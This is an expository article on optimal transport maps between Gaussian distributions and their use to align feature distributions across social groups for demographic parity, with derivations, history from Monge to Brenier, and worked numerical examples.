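# Optimal transport between Gaussian distributions and its use in aligning feature distributions across groups

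## Groups, feature distributions and what alignment means

Optimal transport finds the way to turn one probability distribution into another with the least total movement. The solution usually has no formula and has to be approximated by computer, but for two normal (Gaussian) distributions a short formula gives it exactly. It is an affine map, which combines a linear stretch with a shift. Since the mid-2010s, researchers who study discrimination in automated decisions have applied such maps to data about people. If the measurements of two social groups are roughly normal, the map carries one group's measurements onto the other's distribution, and a model that uses only the mapped data then treats the groups alike on average.

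### Two groups and one score

A lender that decides on loan applications by computer might hold a list of numbers for each applicant, called features, such as income, length of credit history and the share of available credit in use. A model, usually fitted to past cases, turns the features into a single score, and the lender approves everyone whose score exceeds some threshold. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that the best possible yes-or-no rule can generally be written as a threshold on a score, where the score is the probability of a good outcome given the features.

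Suppose the applicants belong to two groups, 0 and 1, and the features have a different distribution in each. For example, *Classification* works through Federal Reserve data from 2003 on the credit scores of 174,047 people in the United States, in which the distribution of scores depends strongly on race.

Deleting the group column from the data does little about this, because the other columns still contain information about group membership. Suppose a feature is normally distributed in both groups with the same spread, and the two averages differ by only a fifth of a standard deviation. If the groups are equally large, the best guess of a person's group from that feature alone is right 54% of the time. With 100 such independent features it is right 84% of the time, and with 400 about 98%. A model without the group column can therefore behave almost as if it had one. *Fair Data Representation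 for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (Xu and Strohmer, 2023) describes the result in legal terms, saying that dropping the column removes disparate treatment (direct discrimination) but leaves disparate impact (indirect discrimination) in place.

The averages of the features within a group form the mean vector μ. The covariance matrix Σ is a square table with each feature's variance (the square of its standard deviation) on the diagonal. Every other entry measures how strongly two features rise and fall together. The multivariate normal distribution N(μ, Σ) extends the bell curve to several features. The mean and covariance determine it completely, and any weighted sum of features with this distribution follows an ordinary bell curve.

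The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix can matter a good deal. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, but are uncorrelated in group 0 and have a correlation of 0.8 in group 1. Comparing the groups one feature at a time shows no difference. But the sum of the two features has a standard deviation of 1.41 in group 0 and 1.90 in group 1, so 7.9% of group 0 and 14.6% of group 1 score above a threshold of 2. Aligning two groups therefore means making the joint distribution of all the features the same.

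### Demographic parity

Demographic parity requires a model's outputs to have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no decision, this means equal acceptance rates. For a score, the whole distribution must match across groups. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) calls this stricter requirement strong demographic parity and justifies it by noting that equal acceptance rates at one threshold do not guarantee equal rates at another.

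Two groups have equal pass rates at every pass mark only if their score distributions are identical. Let a test score follow N(50, 10²) in group 0 and N(60, 5²) in group 1. A pass mark of 70 is two standard deviations above the mean in both groups, so 2.3% of each group pass, and an auditor who checked only that mark would report parity. At a mark of 60, 16% of group 0 pass, compared with 50% of group 1. At 75 the gap reverses, with 0.6% of group 0 passing and 0.1% of group 1.

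Parity is a contested goal, especially where the groups differ for reasons that a decision may legitimately take into account. Methods for achieving it differ in where they intervene. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) gives the usual division: pre-processing modifies the data, in-processing builds a fairness constraint into model training, and post-processing adjusts the outputs of a trained model. Repair, which changes features or scores by a rule that depends on group, can happen before or after training.

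Repairing the scores works on any model, including one whose insides nobody can inspect, and needs no retraining. Xu and Strohmer list the drawbacks. Someone has to redo the repair for each new or modified model, and the group label has to stay with every record until the last step. Also, if one organisation repairs its scores and a second combines them with other columns, the second organisation's model has no parity guarantee. Features need repairing only once, before any model is trained. This loses some accuracy compared with building the constraint into training, because the repair is not tailored to a particular model, but for the same reason it works for any model.

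### Why aligned features give parity for every model

Write X̃ for the repaired features, A for the group and f for any model that takes X̃ as its only input. Suppose X̃ has the same distribution in both groups. Then for any set C of possible outputs,

P(f(X̃) ∈ C | A = a) = P(X̃ ∈ f⁻¹(C) | A = a),

where f⁻¹(C) is the set of feature values that f sends into C. The right-hand side is a probability about X̃ alone, so it is the same for a = 0 and a = 1, and the left-hand side must be too. That is the whole proof.

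The result is useful because it requires so little of f. The model may be a linear formula, a neural network or a clerk's rule of thumb, and it may have been fitted to prejudiced past decisions. Even a model built to guess people's group will do no better than chance. Xu and Strohmer state the result for every measurable function, which includes any model that anyone could run. *Classification* derives the same result from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing a variable cannot add information the variable lacked. A decision is itself a function of the score, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) note in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, so parity in the features carries over to the score and then to the decision at every threshold.

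The argument requires that all of the model's inputs are aligned jointly and that the model does not receive the group label. A single unrepaired column can bring the difference back. If the label is a second input, the output is f(X̃, A), which can differ between groups. For example, the model could add five points for group 1. Using a separate threshold for each group can also break parity, even when the score itself satisfies it.

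Alignment also depends on the population. Parikh and colleagues prove that if the rate of positive outcomes changes in one group and nothing else about the model or data does, features that had the same distribution in both groups can stop matching. The gap measured in a finite sample will also rarely be exactly zero. In their experiments, they aligned the internal features of models on two census datasets, using a neural method rather than a Gaussian map. The gap in acceptance rates fell from 0.40 to 0.04 on one dataset and from 0.30 to 0.01 on the other. Accuracy also fell. The probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one dropped from 0.89 to 0.79 on the first dataset and from 0.90 to 0.71 on the second. The proof does not guarantee accuracy, and a model that gave everyone the same score would satisfy it perfectly.

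### Moving one distribution onto another

We can produce features with the same distribution by using a transport map. A transport map from one distribution to another is a rule T that sends each point x to T(x), such that if X follows the first distribution, T(X) follows the second. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) introduce the idea in *Statistical Optimal Transport* with a pile of sand and a ditch of the same volume. Workers move the sand at each point x to T(x), and T is a valid map if this exactly fills the ditch.

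Many maps can carry one distribution onto another. The squared-distance cost of a map T is the average of ‖x − T(x)‖², the squared distance that a point travels, and the optimal map minimizes this cost. The square root of the minimum cost is the W₂ distance between the two distributions. In fairness repair, the cost measures how much the repair distorts people's data. *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018) frames the problem as bringing the groups to a common distribution, so that any classifier satisfies parity, without modifying the original data too much.

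Return to the test scores, N(50, 10²) in group 0 and N(60, 5²) in group 1, and leave group 1 where it is. Adding ten points to everyone in group 0 would equalise the means, but the spreads would still differ, and a pass mark of 70 would now let through 16% of group 0 against 2.3% of group 1. The spread has to shrink as well, from 10 to 5. An affine map of a normal variable is again normal, so it is enough to get the mean and the standard deviation right, and this rule does both:

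T(x) = 60 + 0.5(x − 50).

The optimal transport map from N(μ₀, σ₀²) to N(μ₁, σ₁²) is T(x) = μ₁ + (σ₁/σ₀)(x − μ₀). With several features, a matrix built from matrix square roots replaces the ratio σ₁/σ₀.

| Original score in group 0 | Standard deviations from the group 0 mean | Percentile in group 0 | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −2 | 2nd | 50 |
| 40 | −1 | 16th | 55 |
| 50 | 0 | 50th | 60 |
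| 60 | +1 | 84th | 65 |
| 70 | +2 | 98th | 70 |
| 80 | +3 | 99.9th | 75 |

The map raises a score of 40 to 55 and leaves a score of 70 unchanged. It lowers scores above 70, even though the repair raises the group's average by ten points.

The map T is increasing, so it preserves the order of people within group 0. It also preserves each person's standard score, the number of standard deviations between that person and the group mean, because (T(x) − 60)/5 = (x − 50)/10 for every x. For example, someone one standard deviation below the mean of group 0 is mapped to one standard deviation below the mean of group 1.

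There is another affine map that gives the right mean and spread, T′(x) = 60 − 0.5(x − 50). It fills the ditch just as well, but it turns the group upside down and sends the best scorers to the bottom. The squared-distance cost rules it out. For any way of pairing scores X from group 0 with scores Y from group 1, the average squared distance is

(μ₀ − μ₁)² + σ₀² + σ₁² − 2 Cov(X, Y).

Only the covariance depends on the pairing, and it cannot exceed σ₀σ₁. It reaches that limit exactly when Y is an increasing affine function of X, as it is under T. In the example, the cost of T is 100 + 100 + 25 − 100 = 125, compared with 225 for pairing people at random and 325 for the upside-down map. The smallest cost simplifies to (μ₀ − μ₁)² + (σ₀ − σ₁)², so the W₂ distance is √125, or about 11.2. *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) represents each normal distribution as a point, with its mean on one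 axis and its standard deviation on the other. W₂ is then the straight-line distance between the points, here (50, 10) and (60, 5).

On a line, the optimal plan always matches values in order from lowest to highest, whether or not the distributions are Gaussian, as Galichon and Henry (2026) show in *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport*. According to *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), the same holds for any cost that is a convex function of distance, so the choice of squared distance matters little in one dimension.

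*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) argues that a repair that preserves rank within each group changes the values but still lets a selection algorithm prefer stronger applicants to weaker ones. Xu and Strohmer give the example of university admission on a single test score, where the best fair rule admits the same top percentage of each group. With one feature, a single threshold on the repaired data is equivalent to a separate threshold for each group on the original data. With the numbers above, a pass mark of 65 on the repaired scores admits the top 16% of both groups, which corresponds to original marks of 60 for group 0 and 65 for group 1. People with equal original scores can therefore receive different repaired scores, as when a 55 in group 1 stays at 55 but a 55 in group 0 becomes 62.5.

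The map is also reversible, so a model that receives the group label can undo the repair. The repair step needs the label, because only group 0's scores change, but the model must not receive it. For example, a model given a repaired score of 55 and the applicant's membership in group 0 can compute 50 + 2 × (55 − 60) = 40, the applicant's original score.

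## 1781 to 1991: the transport map between two Gaussians

With several features, infinitely many matrices could replace the ratio σ₁/σ₀ and give group 0 the covariance of group 1. In the early 1980s, statisticians worked out which of these matrices moves people's feature values least, using ideas that go back to the eighteenth century.

### Monge, Kantorovich and the first Gaussian results

The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781, in a memoir on moving excavated earth into embankments. He and later writers minimised the distance travelled, not its square. Knott and Smith (1984) point out in *On the Optimal Mapping of Distributions* that these writers found conditions a best map must meet but almost no way of computing one.

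Monge's version also has no solution in some cases. A map sends everything at a point x to a single destination, so if all the sand lies in one spot, no map can fill two ditches. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich fixed this in 1942 (Thorpe, *Introduction to Optimal Transport*, 2018) by replacing the map with a plan, a joint distribution of starting points X and destinations Y, which lets the sand at one point go to several destinations. Peyré, in *Numerical Optimal Transport and its Applications*, counts this reformulation as the start of the changes that turned an old problem into a practical tool.

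A plan always exists, since pairing starting points and destinations at random gives one. The total cost is a linear function of the plan, so the problem is a linear program and has a dual problem. The dual can be pictured as a haulier who charges f(x) to collect a load at x and g(y) to deliver it at y, and never charges more for a trip than it costs, so f(x) + g(y) ≤ ‖x − y‖². For given charges, the haulier's total bill depends only on the two distributions and cannot exceed the cost of any plan. If the bill equals the cost of a particular plan, no other plan can cost less.

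For one feature, the answer was familiar by the mid-twentieth century, and Knott and Smith credit Fréchet and Hoeffding, among others. For two or more features, they wrote in 1984 that very few results existed. The exception was the normal distribution, for which Dowson and Landau (1982) published a formula for the least cost in *The Fréchet distance between multivariate normal distributions*. Olkin and Pukelsheim (1982) solved the same problem independently in *The Distance between Two Random Vectors with Given Dispersion Matrices*, and learned of the other paper only while proofreading their own for publication. Givens and Shortt (1984) also derived the distance between Gaussians, as the main result of a broader study of such distances, *A class of Wasserstein metrics for probability distributions*.

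### Reducing the problem to one unknown matrix

Let X be the features of a random member of group 0, with distribution N(μ₀, Σ₀). A transport plan pairs X with a position Y, which has distribution N(μ₁, Σ₁). Both distributions are fixed, so plans differ only in how they pair X with Y.

The means drop out first. Let X° = X − μ₀ and Y° = Y − μ₁ be the centred features, which average to zero. Then X − Y = (μ₀ − μ₁) + (X° − Y°). When we square this and take the average, written E, the cross term vanishes:

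E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + E‖X° − Y°‖².

Every plan pays the first term, so only the second matters for the choice. Write tr for the trace of a square matrix, the sum of its diagonal entries. The average of ‖X°‖² is the sum of the variances in group 0, which is tr Σ₀, and likewise for group 1. Expanding the square gives

E‖X° − Y°‖² = tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁ − 2 tr Ψ,

where Ψ is the cross-covariance matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the average of X°ᵢY°ⱼ, so its diagonal measures how closely each feature in group 0 follows the same feature in the paired position. The cheapest plan is the one with the largest tr Ψ.

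Ψ cannot be just any matrix, because X° and Y° can only be so closely related. If we put the two lists of features end to end, the longer list has the covariance matrix

[[Σ₀, Ψ], [Ψᵀ, Σ₁]],

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Any weighted sum of features has a variance, and no variance is negative. A symmetric matrix that gives no weighted sum a negative variance is positive semidefinite. It is positive definite if, in addition, only the all-zero weights give variance zero. So the big matrix has to be positive semidefinite, and for positive definite Σ₁ this is equivalent to requiring that

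Σ₀ − Ψ Σ₁⁻¹ Ψᵀ

be positive semidefinite. This smaller matrix, the Schur complement, is the covariance left over in X° after we subtract the best linear prediction of X° from Y°. With one feature the condition becomes ψ² ≤ σ₀²σ₁², which is the limit on the covariance in the one-feature case.

Every Ψ that meets the condition is also the cross-covariance of some jointly normal pair with the two given covariances, so the search over all possible plans reduces to a search over matrices.

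### Solving it by duality

Olkin and Pukelsheim bound tr Ψ from above with an argument that needs one more square. Take any positive definite matrix S. The vector S^(1/2)X° − S^(−1/2)Y° has an average squared length, which cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

0 ≤ tr(Σ₀S) + tr(Σ₁S⁻¹) − 2 tr Ψ.

In the cross term S^(1/2) meets S^(−1/2) and the two cancel, so tr Ψ appears there on its own. Hence, for every admissible Ψ and every S,

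2 tr Ψ ≤ tr(Σ₀S) + tr(Σ₁S⁻¹).

The left side depends only on the pairing and the right side only on S. This is the haulier's argument again, with charges f(x) = ‖x‖² − xᵀSx and g(y) = ‖y‖² − yᵀS⁻¹y.

The two sides are equal only if the squared vector is always zero, which means S^(1/2)X° = S^(−1/2)Y°, or Y° = SX°. So if any S closes the gap, the optimal plan is a linear map, and S itself is the map. The covariance of SX° is SΣ₀S, so S has to satisfy

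S Σ₀ S = Σ₁.

Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017) derive the same equation using calculus in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*. The right side of the bound is a convex function of S, and they set its derivative to zero.

To solve the equation, write A for the unknown and multiply both sides by Σ₀^(1/2) from the left and from the right. The left side becomes a perfect square:

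(Σ₀^(1/2) A Σ₀^(1/2))² = Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2).

The matrix in brackets on the left is positive definite whenever A is, and a positive definite matrix has only one positive definite square root. So the bracket must equal (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2), and undoing the multiplication leaves a single solution:

A = Σ₀^(−1/2) (Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₀^(−1/2).

Putting the means back gives the Gaussian transport map, T(x) = μ₁ + A(x − μ₀). Bhatia and colleagues identify A as the matrix geometric mean of Σ₀⁻¹ and Σ₁. With a single feature, A is the square root of (1/σ₀²) × σ₁², which is σ₁/σ₀, the ratio from the one-feature map.

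For the cost we need tr Ψ at the optimum. There Ψ = Σ₀A, whose trace equals that of Σ₀^(1/2)AΣ₀^(1/2), and so

W₂² = ‖μ₀ − μ₁‖² + tr(Σ₀ + Σ₁ − 2(Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2))^(1/2)).

Dowson and Landau write the last term as 2(Σ₀Σ₁)^(1/2), a different form with the same trace, because Σ₀Σ₁ and Σ₀^(1/2)Σ₁Σ₀^(1/2) have the same eigenvalues. They call the quantity the Fréchet distance. Bhatia and colleagues note that quantum information physicists call its covariance part the Bures distance.

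The bound uses only means and covariances. The argument needs the distributions to be Gaussian only at the end, where this guarantees that matching the target's mean and covariance is enough to match the whole distribution.

The derivation assumes that Σ₀ has an inverse, which it lacks if some combination of features never varies in group 0. Olkin and Pukelsheim extend the result to such cases, provided that group 1 varies only in directions in which group 0 also varies. This condition rules out, for example, a table with a single feature that varies in group 1 but has the same value for everyone in group 0. In that case, a map must send everyone in group 0 to the same place, so it cannot create group 1's spread. Only a plan that splits people at random between destinations could do that.

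### Brenier's theorem

Another argument that T is optimal doesn't depend on the matrix algebra and applies to far more than Gaussians. Knott and Smith proved in 1984 that a smooth, invertible map carrying one distribution to another is optimal for squared distance if its matrix of partial derivatives is symmetric and positive semidefinite at every point. They noted that this condition is equivalent to the map being the gradient (the vector of slopes) of a convex function (one that curves upward like a bowl).

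The proof that the gradient of a convex function φ is an optimal transport map uses duality. Define the conjugate φ*(y) as the largest value of x·y − φ(x) over all x. Then x·y ≤ φ(x) + φ*(y) for every x and y, with equality when y is the gradient of φ at x. Averaging over any transport plan gives E[X·Y] ≤ E[φ(X)] + E[φ*(Y)]. The right side is the same for all plans because they have the same marginals, and the gradient map attains equality. The gradient map therefore maximizes E[X·Y], which is equivalent to minimizing E[‖X − Y‖²] because the marginals also fix E[‖X‖²] and E[‖Y‖²].

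The Gaussian map passes the test directly. It is the gradient of

φ(x) = μ₁·x + ½ (x − μ₀)ᵀ A (x − μ₀),

and this quadratic is convex because A is positive definite. An affine map x ↦ Mx + b is the gradient of some function only if M is symmetric, as Knott and Smith observe, so symmetry is the thing to look for in a formula that claims to be optimal.

Their theorem left open whether such a map always exists and whether there could be more than one. Yann Brenier, a French mathematician who came to the problem from the numerical simulation of incompressible fluids, answered both questions. He published a first version of the result in 1987, before he had heard of Knott and Smith's paper, and the full account in *Polar Factorization and Monotone Rearrangement of Vector-Valued Functions* (Brenier, 1991). In the form now in general use, Brenier's theorem covers two distributions with finite variances,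 the first of which has a density. It states that exactly one map carries the first distribution onto the second with the least squared-distance cost, and that this is the only map between them that is the gradient of a convex function.

Brenier's proof required one of the distributions to be confined to a bounded region, which excludes Gaussians, though Brenier expected the restriction to be unnecessary. McCann (1995), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Measure-Preserving Maps*, removed it with a more geometric proof. T had already been proved optimal for Gaussians by 1984, and the general theorem adds that no nonlinear map does equally well.

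With several features, being the gradient of a convex function is the closest equivalent of being increasing. For any two people x and x′ in group 0, the inner product of x − x′ and T(x) − T(x′) is never negative, so the map cannot reverse their positions relative to each other. McCann adds that if every point x moves to T(x) in a straight line at constant speed, no two points meet on the way. The map can still change the order of two people on a single feature, as the example below shows.

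### A worked example with two features

Suppose group 0 has mean (0, 0) and uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 1, while group 1 has mean (1, 2) and strongly correlated features:

Σ₀ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], Σ₁ = [[4.25, 2.5], [2.5, 2]].

The correlation in group 1 is 2.5/√(4.25 × 2), or about 0.86. The first feature has almost the same spread in both groups, so their shapes differ mainly in the second feature's variance and in the correlation.

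The square root of a diagonal matrix is easy, and Σ₀^(1/2) = [[2, 0], [0, 1]]. The product inside the formula is

Σ₀^(1/2) Σ₁ Σ₀^(1/2) = [[17, 5], [5, 2]].

Its square root is [[4, 1], [1, 1]], as squaring confirms: 4 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 17, 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5 and 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. Multiplying by Σ₀^(−1/2) on both sides divides the top left entry by 4 and the off-diagonal entries by 2, so

A = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]].

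We can check that A gives the right covariance. AΣ₀ = [[4, 0.5], [2, 1]], and multiplying this by A gives [[4.25, 2.5], [2.5, 2]], which is Σ₁. A is symmetric and its eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, both positive, so the map is optimal. Written out feature by feature, it is

new first feature = 1 + x₁ + 0.5x₂,
new second feature = 2 + 0.5x₁ + x₂.

The map adds half of each feature's original value to the other, which creates the correlation that group 0 lacked. A person at (2, 1) goes to (1 + 2 + 0.5, 2 + 1 + 1) = (3.5, 4). The average person, at (0, 0), goes to the group 1 mean of (1, 2), and someone at (−2, −1) goes to (−1.5, 0).

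The map sends two members of group 0, at (2, 0) and (1.5, 2), to (3, 3) and (3.5, 4.75). The first person starts ahead on the first feature but ends up behind, because the second person's high value on the second feature also raises their new value on the first. The one-feature map of the previous section never reorders people within a group, but with several correlated features, the optimal map does not always preserve the ranking on each feature.

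W₂² is the sum of a term for the means and a term for the covariances. The means contribute 1² + 2² = 5. The covariances contribute tr Σ₀ + tr Σ₁ − 2 tr [[4, 1], [1, 1]] = 5 + 6.25 − 10 = 1.25. Together they give W₂² = 6.25, so W₂ = 2.5. The shift in means accounts for four fifths of W₂².

With S equal to the identity matrix, the duality bound on 2 tr Ψ is 5 + 6.25 = 11.25, which shows only that the centred cost is at least zero. With S = A, the bound drops to 5 + 5 = 10. A attains 2 tr Ψ = 10, so it is optimal.

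The same formula also works for the earlier pair of groups whose features all had variance 1 and that differed only because the two features had a correlation of 0.8 in group 1. Here Σ₀ is the identity, so A is the square root of Σ₁, approximately [[0.89, 0.45], [0.45, 0.89]]. After the map, the sum of the two features has a standard deviation of 1.90 in both groups, and the gap above the threshold of 2 is gone.

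### Other maps that match the covariances

A is the only positive definite matrix that turns Σ₀ into Σ₁, but many other matrices do too. *The Linear Monge-Kantorovitch Linear Colour Mapping for Example-Based Colour Transfer* (Pitié and Kokaram, 2007) describes them all and uses the same mathematics to recolour a photograph so that its palette matches that of another. Each pixel is a point with three features (red, green and blue), and each picture is a cloud of points.

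Any matrix that does the job has the form

M = Σ₁^(1/2) Q Σ₀^(−1/2),

where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a mirror reflection. Reading from right to left, Σ₀^(−1/2) standardises group 0 into a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. Q turns the cloud, and since a round normal cloud looks the same from every side, the turn leaves its distribution alone. Then Σ₁^(1/2) stretches it into the shape of group 1. Individual people do end up in different places depending on Q, so the choice of Q affects them and the cost.

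The simplest choice is no rotation, which gives Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2). Pitié and Kokaram report that this was a popular method in image processing. The map is optimal only when Σ₀Σ₁ = Σ₁Σ₀, because the optimal matrix must be symmetric and a product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. Geometrically, this means the two clouds have the same principal axes. If both covariance matrices are diagonal, for instance, the map equals A and rescales each feature separately. It is easy to mistake for the optimal map in general because it has the same form as σ₁/σ₀, with matrices in place of numbers.

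Another common choice uses the Cholesky decomposition, which writes a covariance matrix as LLᵀ with L lower triangular (all entries above the diagonal are zero). The map is L₁L₀⁻¹, where L₀ and L₁ are the Cholesky factors of the two groups' covariance matrices. The new first feature depends only on the old first feature, through the ordinary one-feature map, and the new second feature depends on the first two old features. The map depends on the order of the features.

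All these maps appear below, applied to the example. The transport costs exclude the 5 that shifting the mean adds for every map.

| Map | Matrix M | Where (2, 1) goes | Turn | Centred cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, A | [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | (3.50, 4.00) | 0° | 1.25 |
| Σ₁^(1/2)Σ₀^(−1/2) | [[0.95, 0.82], [0.41, 1.15]] | (3.71, 3.97) | 9.5° | 1.39 |
| Cholesky, first feature first | [[1.03, 0], [0.61, 0.73]] | (3.06, 3.94) | 14.0° | 1.55 |
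| Cholesky, second feature first | [[0.53, 1.77], [0, 1.41]] | (3.83, 3.41) | 45.0° | 4.18 |
| Upside-down, −A | [[−1, −0.5], [−0.5, −1]] | (−1.50, 0.00) | 180.0° | 21.25 |

The column of turns comes from the polar factorisation, also in Brenier's 1991 paper. Under mild conditions, any map from one distribution to another equals a rearrangement that leaves the first distribution unchanged, followed by the optimal map. For a matrix M with optimal map A, the rearrangement is A⁻¹M, which leaves Σ₀ unchanged.

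In the second row, the rearrangement moves the person at (2, 1) to about (2.30, 0.82), which lies on the same ellipse of equally likely points in group 0, and A then maps that position to (3.71, 3.97). The rearrangement does not improve the alignment of the groups. After standardising, it is a rotation by some angle δ, and for these two groups the centred cost of any map without a reflection is 11.25 − 10 cos δ. This cost rises slowly when δ is small, which is why the popular map's cost is only 11% above the minimum here. A rotation of 180° gives the upside-down map, the two-feature version of the one that sends the best scorers to the bottom.

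All five maps give group 0 exactly the distribution of group 1, so they work equally well for demographic parity, but they move individuals to different places. For example, −A moves the person at (2, 1), who is above average on both features, to a point below the group 1 average on both.

A still simpler rule rescales each feature separately to the right standard deviation. Its centred cost in the example is 0.18, lower than all of these, because it ignores the correlation between the two features, leaving it at zero when the target is 0.86. Pitié and Kokaram tried this on their pictures and judged the result poor. The Cholesky map was better but gave different colours depending on whether they listed the channels as red, green, blue or in the reverse order. The map with no turn removed that problem but left a pink trace on some grass, which the optimal map did not. These judgements by eye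 on example pictures are modest evidence for preferring the optimal map, and Pitié and Kokaram call its advantage over the runner-up slight.

A causal order among the features can justify the extra transport cost of a triangular map. In *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) move features one at a time, in an order taken from an assumed causal graph, so that each feature changes in light of the ones that influence it. This construction is generally called the Knothe–Rosenblatt map, and for Gaussians with the features in a fixed order it is the Cholesky map. Its dependence on order is useful if the causal order is right, but if nobody knows the order, the choice is arbitrary and can matter a lot, as the gap between 1.55 and 4.18 shows.

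The optimal map depends on the units of the features, which are arbitrary. Squared distance adds up squared differences across features, so a feature in dollars counts far more than the same feature in thousands of dollars. In the example, suppose we halve the scale of the first feature, so that both features have a standard deviation of 1 in group 0. The new optimal map, converted back to the original units, sends (2, 1) to about (3.87, 3.87) instead of (3.5, 4). Both maps align the groups perfectly. Anyone who uses the Gaussian map on a table that mixes incomes, ages and counts therefore has to choose a scale for each column, and those scales affect which map is optimal.

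## 1990 to 2016: non-Gaussian data, partial moves and a common target

Incomes, debts and ages rarely follow a normal distribution, so users of the Gaussian map need to know what it still does when the data aren't Gaussian. Much of the answer follows from the derivation above, which used only means and covariances until its last step.

### A lower bound for any two distributions

Take two groups whose features have finite variances and any shape at all. The duality bound on 2 tr Ψ still holds for every plan that pairs them, and putting S = A gives

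W₂² ≥ W₂²(N(μ₀, Σ₀), N(μ₁, Σ₁)).

Any two distributions are at least as far apart in L² Wasserstein distance as the two Gaussians with the same means and covariances. This inequality is now known as Gelbrich's bound, after Gelbrich (1990). *On a Formula for the L² Wasserstein Metric between Measures on Euclidean and Hilbert Spaces* also proved that the formula for the distance between Gaussians is exact for a much larger class of distributions.

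The derivation shows that the bound is exact only if Y° = AX° with certainty, which means that the optimal plan is the affine map T. This is possible precisely when T carries group 0 onto group 1. Álvarez-Esteban, del Barrio and colleagues (2015), in *A fixed-point approach to barycenters in Wasserstein space*, state this as a theorem and trace it to work from the 1990s. They also note that T is the gradient of a convex function whatever the data, so it is the optimal way to carry any distribution to its image under T. On non-normal data, the Gaussian map is therefore still the optimal way to reach the distribution it produces. That distribution has group 1's mean and covariance but may have a different shape.

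### Families for which the map is exact

With one feature, the map turns one group's distribution exactly into the other's if the two have the same shape up to a shift and a change of scale. Statisticians say such distributions belong to a location-scale family, and their shape can have any amount of skew. If waiting times follow an exponential distribution with mean 2 in group 0 and mean 3 in group 1, the map multiplies every group 0 value by 1.5, which gives the group 1 distribution. The same condition appears in optimisation under fairness constraints, where *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that Gelbrich's bound is asymptotically tight if linear changes of scale turn the groups' random utilities into the same one-dimensional variable.

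With several features, the natural extension is an elliptical distribution. To sample from one, we multiply a uniformly random direction by an independent random length R, then stretch and shift the result with a matrix and a vector. Surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids. Different distributions of R give the Gaussian, the heavier-tailed Student's t and the uniform distribution over a solid ellipsoid. Gelbrich proved that the Gaussian formula holds exactly between any two elliptical distributions with the same distribution of R, provided R is scaled so that Σ is the covariance.

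This follows from the factorisation M = Σ₁^(1/2) Q Σ₀^(−1/2) in the previous section, which gives A for one particular rotation Q. The factorisation works because rotating the standardised data leaves its distribution unchanged, which is true of any rotationally symmetric distribution, whatever the distribution of distances from its centre.

Rotation can change a distribution that is not rotationally symmetric. Álvarez-Esteban and colleagues define a location-scatter family as all the distributions obtained from one reference distribution by applying a positive definite matrix and a shift. They apply the Gaussian formula to every such family, including one whose reference is uniform on a square. The formula is correct when the two covariance matrices have the same principal axes, but not in general. With the covariances from the earlier two-feature example, stretching the square by Σ₀^(1/2)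 gives a rectangle, and stretching it by Σ₁^(1/2) gives a parallelogram with sides along (1.89, 0.82) and (0.82, 1.15). The Gaussian map turns the rectangle into a parallelogram with sides along (2, 1) and (0.5, 1). The two parallelograms have the same mean and covariance but different corners, so the groups still differ after the map, and W₂ is larger than the formula gives.

Taşkesen (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Lie Group Orbits*, explains these cases through symmetry. Suppose both groups come from one reference distribution through invertible transformations g₀ and g₁ that belong to the same family, such as all invertible affine maps. A map from group 0 to group 1 can undo g₀, apply any h in the family that leaves the reference distribution unchanged, and then apply g₁. The lowest transport cost among these maps is an upper bound on the lowest cost among all maps. If the best of these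 maps is the gradient of a convex function, it is optimal among all maps.

For Gaussians the reference is the standard normal and h ranges over rotations and reflections, so an infinite-dimensional problem reduces to choosing one such matrix, Q. A singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into two rotations or reflections and a diagonal part, solves this problem. If Σ₀^(1/2)Σ₁^(1/2) = UΛVᵀ, the best choice is Q = VUᵀ, which gives A. On a line, with increasing transformations, h can only be the identity. A square has only eight symmetries, and the 9.5° turn that A requires in the example above is not one of them. Taşkesen also uses the method to find a new closed form for Wishart distributions, which describe covariance matrices computed from normal samples. The optimal map there is X ↦ AXA, with the same A.

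### What matching the moments leaves undone

Outside these families, the map equalises means and covariances and leaves the rest of the distribution to chance. Let a single feature follow N(0, 1) in group 0. In group 1, let half the people follow N(0.9, 0.19) and the other half N(−0.9, 0.19), so that the group has two humps. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.9² + 0.19 = 1. Both moments already agree, so the Gaussian map is the identity and changes nobody's value. The groups nevertheless fare differently under simple rules:

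| Rule | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value above 0.5 | 30.9% | 41.1% |
| Value above 1 | 15.9% | 20.5% |
| Value above 2 | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Value within 0.3 of the mean | 23.6% | 8.1% |

Group 1 passes more often at the lower marks, but group 0 passes about eight times as often at a mark of 2. Gelbrich's bound for this pair is zero, although the true W₂ distance is about 0.24. The exact transport map is curved and moves people near the middle outwards and people at the extremes inwards, which no affine map can do. For example, it sends 0.2 to about 0.46 and 2 to about 1.64.

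Equal means and variances limit how much acceptance rates can differ between groups, but only loosely. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any group can lie k or more standard deviations above its mean. At two standard deviations that is 20%, so acceptance rates there could in principle differ by as much as 20 percentage points even when the means and variances match exactly.

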